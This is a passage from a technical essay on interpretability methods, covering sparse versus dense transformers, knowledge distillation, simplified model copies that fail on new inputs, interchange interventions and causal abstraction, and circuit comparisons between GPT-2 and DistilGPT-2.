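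A unit with few connections also isn't necessarily readable. In Gao and colleagues' models, the channels of the residual stream took on their meanings during training with sparse weights. But in an ordinary network, a single channel may mix many concepts, so a unit that reads only three channels may read all the concepts mixed into them. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports a similar result in a vision transformer, where pruning made the weights more modular but not the computation.

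### The argument from shared circuits

Without a bridge, findings about a sparse network apply to a dense one only if the two have similar circuits. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that transformers at every scale learn certain circuit patterns, whether their weights are sparse or dense. If so, researchers could study a sparse model to learn what to look for in a large dense one.

The losses of sparse and dense models on individual tokens correlate about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random starts. This is some evidence that sparse and dense models are similar, but it compares only their outputs, and any competent model would have a higher loss on an unpredictable name than on a closing bracket.

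Comparing the circuits directly is difficult because the result depends on the method. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of a transformer to predict steps in simple formal proofs. They compared the ten most important attention heads in the dense model with those in a model with 75% of its weights at zero, and measured overlap as the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both sets. The overlap was 0.67, but many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by the heads' order in the list. When ties were broken at random, the overlap fell to 0.03.

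Groups of connections overlapped by 0.16, about the same as a random baseline. This low overlap doesn't show that the two models solve the proofs differently. Head numbering is arbitrary in separately trained networks, so two networks could use the same mechanism in different heads. In one pair of examples that Sheng and Fu examined, both models followed the same broad path from attention to the MLP layers, but through different components. At 75%, their sparse model also has far more of its weights left than the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues.

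The numbering problem is smaller when the sparse network starts from the dense one's weights. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025), another version of the sparse-attention paper, compares GPT-2 before and after the extra training. On two tasks, the most important heads overlapped by 40–50%. Individual connections between tokens overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues conclude that the sparse model keeps part of the original circuit and reorganises the rest. A sparse model trained from scratch inherits none of the dense model's circuits, so there is less reason to expect its circuits to resemble them.

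The constraint can also change which method is easiest to learn. With sparse attention, Draye and colleagues' small addition model learned a tidy method that the dense version didn't use. A dense network may also contain the sparse network's circuit alongside several others that do the same job, in which case finding that circuit would explain only part of the dense network's behaviour. The argument from shared circuits is therefore a good source of hypotheses about dense models, but each hypothesis must still be tested by intervening on the dense model.

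### Sparse models as objects of study

Sparse models are unlikely to replace dense ones. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as dense models of the same ability. This is partly because an H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in the circuits that can handle scattered ones. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues expect a gap to remain on any hardware.

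They also haven't kept the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things, though much less than in dense models. The researchers suggest that a little superposition may help a network however sparse it is, or that much wider models would remove it.

In a post with the same title as the paper, Gao (leogao, 2025) says the main goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, and treats explaining dense models as secondary. A complete account of even one such model could help develop a general theory of cognition. A sparse model can serve that purpose without resembling existing models or having a dense network as its target, but the circuits still have to be faithful to the sparse model, so Drori's objections apply in full. In a comment on the post, Daniel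 Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to circuits for a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

For the most capable dense models, Gao and colleagues propose bridged sparse models that cover only a narrow range of text, such as cases of deception or refusal. This would take far fewer resources than explaining a whole model. But a bridge trained only on such text would be unconstrained on all other text, like the parameter decomposition that Vigouroux and Sharkey trained on only two prompts. The bridge could match the dense model on every example of deception in the training data and still miss a mechanism for deception that those examples never activate.

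## Distilled students and simplified copies

Distillation connects two networks more loosely than bridges do, which force a sparse network to agree with a dense one at every layer. In distillation, a student network, usually the smaller of the two, learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed teacher network. Engineers mostly use this to reduce the compute needed to run a model, but people sometimes offer a readable student as an explanation of its teacher. If a short decision tree gives the same answers as a large network, a person can read the tree to predict what the network will do.

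### What remains of the teacher

The student usually learns from the teacher's probabilities and not just its top answer. If the teacher gives answer i a score fᵢ, its softened probability is

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ/T) / Σ exp(fⱼ/T)

where T is a number called the temperature. Suppose an image classifier scores "cat" 5, "dog" 2 and "car" 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. At T = 4 they are 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16, so the student also learns that the teacher finds a dog more plausible than a car.

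With s(x; φ) for a student with weights φ, and the earlier notation for the teacher, distillation is:

minimise over φ:  E[ d( s(x; φ), f(x; θ) ) ]

Distillation uses the teacher's weights θ only to produce the outputs that the student learns to match. A substitution test also keeps them in the network around the simplified part, and a co-trained constraint doesn't use them at all. The student is therefore trained to match the teacher's behaviour but contains no part of the teacher. One can think of distillation as a substitution test that replaces the whole network. The rule "output x1" passed such a test in the two-input example, although the network it replaced read only x2.

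Students often fail to match even the outputs of their teachers. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found that students could predict very differently from their teachers despite having the capacity to match them perfectly. In one experiment, both networks were ResNet-56 image classifiers, so the student would have matched the teacher perfectly if it had learned the same weights. Students failed to match their teachers even on the original training images, so the researchers examined whether training was to blame. When a student has the same architecture as its teacher, this failure can accompany better accuracy on new images.

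A poor match is therefore weak evidence that no student of that kind could match the teacher. Agreement also has to be measured separately from test scores. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) again found agreement below 100% in every case, although students that agreed more with their teachers gained more from distillation. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation raised agreement, but agreement correlated only weakly with student performance.

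### Copies that fail on new kinds of input

A copy that matches the original model on familiar inputs may differ from it on others. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) showed this with small transformers. Each copy has one simplified attention head and is otherwise identical to the original, so these are substitution tests, and the copies have much less freedom than a distilled student.

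The first task was to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The networks had two layers with one attention head each. The first layer seems to compute each token's nesting depth, and the second finds the most recent open bracket at the right depth. After training on 200,000 sequences, the networks were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets. On sequences with deeper nesting than in training, they predicted the right closing bracket about 75% of the time.

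Friedman and colleagues simplified the second head's 32-dimensional queries and keys in two ways. Dimensionality reduction kept only the few directions in which the vectors varied most. Clustering grouped the vectors and replaced each one with the centre of its group. The researchers fitted both methods to 1,000 training sequences.

The four-dimensional copy matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the copy's predictions differed considerably from the original's. An eight-dimensional copy did badly at nesting depths 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded.

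The copies seem to keep coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and lose finer differences. In an invented example, odd and even depths differ by a signal of ±1, while a signal of ±0.1 separates depth 3 from depth 5. Dropping the weaker signal gives an FVU of only about 0.01, but the copy can then pick a bracket two levels off. Familiar sequences may not contain such a bracket, so this error may not appear on them.

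The original network handles the new arrangements almost perfectly, so a description that fails on them has missed something the network does reliably. One could object, as with permuted inputs, that unfamiliar sequences test only how a network extrapolates, but the objection is weak here because the original performs so well.

A third simplification put all of the head's attention on the token with the highest score, which requires no data to fit. The resulting copy was faithful on every test except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. This can happen if the original gives 0.4 of its attention to the right bracket and 0.3 to each of two brackets of another type. The wrong type then gets 0.6 in total, so the original may choose it, while the copy attends only to the right bracket and answers correctly. The copy is still unfaithful on deeper nesting, because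 anyone who relied on it would underestimate how often the original makes mistakes.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer networks that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the networks on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one head at a time and measured how often the simplified network agreed with the original, counting only characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently lower in the new languages, and the gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. Reducing one head from 64 to 16 dimensions lowered agreement on these words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in a new language. This head appears to be an induction head, like those that copy letters in GPT-2.

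The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, perhaps because the surrounding code often indicates which bracket comes next. Fitting the simplifications to more varied data might close some gaps, but a feature can matter for unfamiliar inputs and still vary too little to survive simplification.

### Moving a value from one run to another

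Testing a simplified copy on new inputs exposes its errors only if someone tries inputs where it differs from the original. An *interchange intervention* (also called activation patching) tests the internal steps directly. It takes an internal value from a run on one input (the source) and puts it into a run on another (the base). The network produces this value itself, whereas it may never produce a zero or an average, but the combination with the rest of the base run may still be new.

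Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a network that decides whether two pairs of inputs are alike in being equal or unequal:

(x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4)

The hypothesis is that the network checks each pair first and then compares the results. Two neurons stand for the first check:

ReLU(x1 − x2),  ReLU(x2 − x1)

Both neurons are 0 when x1 and x2 are equal. Suppose the base input is (1, 1, 0, 1), where only the first pair is equal, so the answer is "no". The source input is (1, 0, 0, 0), where the first pair is unequal. Copying the two neurons' values from the source to the base should make the network treat both pairs as unequal and answer "yes". If the network computed its answer from the four inputs by another route, it would still answer "no". The same intervention would show that the cross-layer transcoder skipped the second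 step of Lange's logic network.

An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if such predictions hold for every permitted intervention. In symbols,

τ( network after intervention i ) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

where τ translates the network's internal state into the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the interventions. This is a version of mechanistic faithfulness, but only for the steps that the algorithm names.

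Interchange interventions can also find differences between networks with identical outputs. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to compute parity (whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones), and all 30 were 100% accurate. For each network, it looked for the smallest set of hidden units whose values could be copied from a run on another sequence to make the output follow that sequence, with a success threshold of 0.9. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. A student that matches its teacher's outputs perfectly could likewise spread the computation over more or fewer units than its teacher does.

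### Training a network to have the right steps

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned the test into a training method, interchange intervention training. The experimenter first decides which neurons should hold each of the algorithm's variables. Write N(b, s) for the network's output on base b after those neurons take their values from source s, and A(b, s) for the algorithm's output after the matching swap. Training then includes the loss

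E[ L( N(b, s), A(b, s) ) ]

averaged over pairs of inputs. The gradient changes the network's weights until the chosen neurons have the required effects. *InterpBench* used a stricter form of this method to build its transformers with known circuits.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses the method to predict blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes. It notes that if the loss reaches zero, the algorithm is guaranteed to be a causal abstraction of the network. As with any co-trained constraint, the guarantee covers only the network that training produces.

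Causal distillation, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses a teacher network in place of the algorithm. The experimenter makes matching swaps in both networks and trains the student to reproduce the teacher's altered output as well as its ordinary one, which in effect turns a perturbation test into a training objective.

The two-input example shows what this adds. Because x1 and x2 are equal throughout the training data, a student that outputs x1 matches a teacher that outputs x2. Suppose both inputs are +1 in the base and −1 in the source, and only x2 is copied from the source into the base. The teacher then outputs −1 but the student outputs +1, so training penalises the student. Training still doesn't constrain how the student computes between the matched places, and agreement on swaps used in training is weaker evidence than agreement on new ones.

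To check a finished network, researchers keep its weights fixed and look for the places where it might store the algorithm's variables, whereas to train a new one, they fix the places and change the weights. The software library *pyvene* (2024) supports both. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that in both cases the researcher supplies the structure and the network doesn't discover it.

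### Maps that can fit any algorithm

A variable may be spread over many neurons, so checking for it usually involves some learning. A common method, distributed alignment search, freezes the network and learns a rotation of a layer's activations, so that swapping certain rotated coordinates has the effect the algorithm predicts. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. The rotation is an *alignment map*, a reversible translation between the network's activations and the coordinates to be swapped.

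Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, even if the swapped values must come from real inputs. The proof needs some further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
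- No layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some internal state that produces it.
- The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.

A map can then do the computing that the experimenter credits to the network. Roughly, it can recover the whole input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and write an internal state that makes the network give that answer.

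Experiments showed that training can find such maps. Sutter and colleagues used prompts like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order in which the names occur, then picks a name based on that order. With a flexible map, interchange accuracy reached 100% in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On the equality task, the most flexible maps scored over 80% in a small random network. A simplified part with too much freedom creates the same loophole, but here the freedom is in the map.

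The obvious reply is to limit the map, for example by requiring it to be linear. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the ability to do the task began to appear around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before that point, while linear maps followed the model's own performance more closely. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. Some variables may also be encoded non-linearly, and a linear map would miss them.

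A restricted map doesn't always find the variable one looks for. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carry digit in two versions of a language model doing addition. It trained rotations on 1,024 pairs of problems and tested them on 64 new pairs. The swap produced the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) in one version and eight pairs (12.5%) in the other. Such a failure can mean that the carry is absent, but it can also mean that the search covered the wrong layer or that the carry isn't stored linearly.

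Even linear maps can produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can link unrelated features into something that imitates the hypothesised variable. A somewhat more flexible map could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Such a false match doesn't prove that the model lacks the real variable. *Parasite Features* still recommends flexible maps where simple ones fail.

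A better reply is to test whether the maps generalise. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names that had not appeared in training, interchange accuracy was low. A map that had found how the model represents name order should have worked for new names too. The maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so the test has to change whatever the map could have memorised. Geiger, Harding and Icard also favour using generalisation and prediction to decide which maps to allow. They relate the question to an old dispute in philosophy, in which critics argued that if any mapping counts, almost any physical system implements almost any computation.

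I think a randomly initialised network should also be a standard control. If a map scores as well on that network as on the trained one, its score is not evidence of what training produced.

### Do distilled language models keep their teacher's circuits?

Several groups have compared GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, with DistilGPT-2, a six-layer student. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, studied how the two models continue a series of numbers scattered through a text. They found heads that appear to have the same function in both models, ablated each one, and measured how far the model's preference for the right number fell. Layers and heads are numbered from zero.

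| Function | GPT-2 head | Fall | DistilGPT-2 head | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | 33% | Layer 2, head 4 | 88% |
| Moves them to the last token | Layer 7, head 11 | 42% | Layer 3, head 11 | 73% |
| Computes the next number | Layer 9, head 1 | 35% | Layer 4, head 1 | 78% |

The student also seems to merge the work of two MLP layers into one, and it lacks a head that the teacher uses to detect repeated items. Haskins and Adams conclude that the student depends more on each remaining part because it has fewer backups. Part of the difference comes from using percentages, because the student's preference for the right number was weaker to begin with (a score difference of 3.75, against 6.11 for the teacher). In absolute terms, the falls are about 2.0 and 3.3 for the first row, 2.5 and 2.7 for the second, and 2.1 and 2.9 for the third. Haskins and Adams also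 found larger average falls in the students of BERT and Llama 3.1 8B.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared the same two GPT-2 models on other tasks. When the models had to complete a span of years with a later year, the student put 0.750 of its probability on valid years, and the teacher put 0.855. They too matched the teacher's head 1 in layer 9 with the student's head 1 in layer 4, and the two heads' attention patterns had an average correlation of 0.945. They describe the student as moving the mechanism into its shallower stack of layers.

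There may be a simpler explanation. DistilGPT-2's developers initialized it by copying every other layer from GPT-2. In all three rows of the table, the student's head has the same number as the teacher's. With 12 heads per layer, this would happen by chance about once in 1,700 cases, and training the student to match the teacher's outputs doesn't explain why the numbers agree. We would expect them to agree if the student's layers 2, 3 and 4 began as copies of the teacher's layers 4, 7 and 9. These heads are therefore poor evidence that distillation passes on mechanisms. A better test would use a student with the same architecture, trained from random weights on the same outputs.

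Copying layers from the teacher didn't preserve every ability. On sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, GPT-2 named the right recipient 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest, but did not test, that the student favours the name that appears twice. They found no student head that functions like the teacher's "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the end. Haskins and Adams had reported a loose match for one of these heads, based on a similar attention pattern but with much less attention on the right name. Since the student fails the task, this resemblance can't mean that the mechanism was preserved.

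Faumi and Sumanathilaka propose that a circuit survives if its steps fit into the student's depth. That is plausible, but they compared only two circuits, and both depend on late layers in the teacher.

Measuring the similarity of whole models is also difficult. Haskins and Adams match each component of the teacher with the most similar one in the student, then combine that similarity with how close the two are in importance. The average score was 0.92 on the names task, which the student can't do. It was still 0.77 for GPT-2 and DistilBERT on number sequences, although DistilBERT has a different teacher and reads text in both directions. A high score therefore doesn't by itself show that two models work alike.

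### Adding the circuit to the training loss

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, tested what a student learns when training also covers internal steps. Their teacher was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the students had 1 and 3 billion. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one of the boxes. They paired attention heads whose ablation left the student and the teacher with similar performance, then trained the student with

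L_task + λ Σ (1 − CKA)

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether pairs of inputs with similar activations in one head also have similar activations in another. It is 1 when the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation or a change of scale.

The larger student's accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.78 with ordinary distillation and to 0.82 with the added loss, compared with the teacher's 0.85. When they paired the heads at random instead, accuracy fell to 0.63. They then examined the smaller student on new prompts:

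| Measure | Before training | Teacher's answers only | With matched heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA of paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention on the right object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Rank correlation of causal importance | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

Training on answers alone hardly changed how similar the heads were. CKA rose to 0.71 when training optimized for it, which is unsurprising. The other two rows are better evidence that some of the mechanism carried over, because neither quantity was in the loss. But a correlation of 0.55 still leaves large differences in what the paired heads do. CKA compares activations without intervening on them, so it constrains the student less than causal distillation does.

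The method also requires someone to find the teacher's circuit first. It can then give a student some of the teacher's steps, but the student can't serve as the original explanation of those steps because they were already known.
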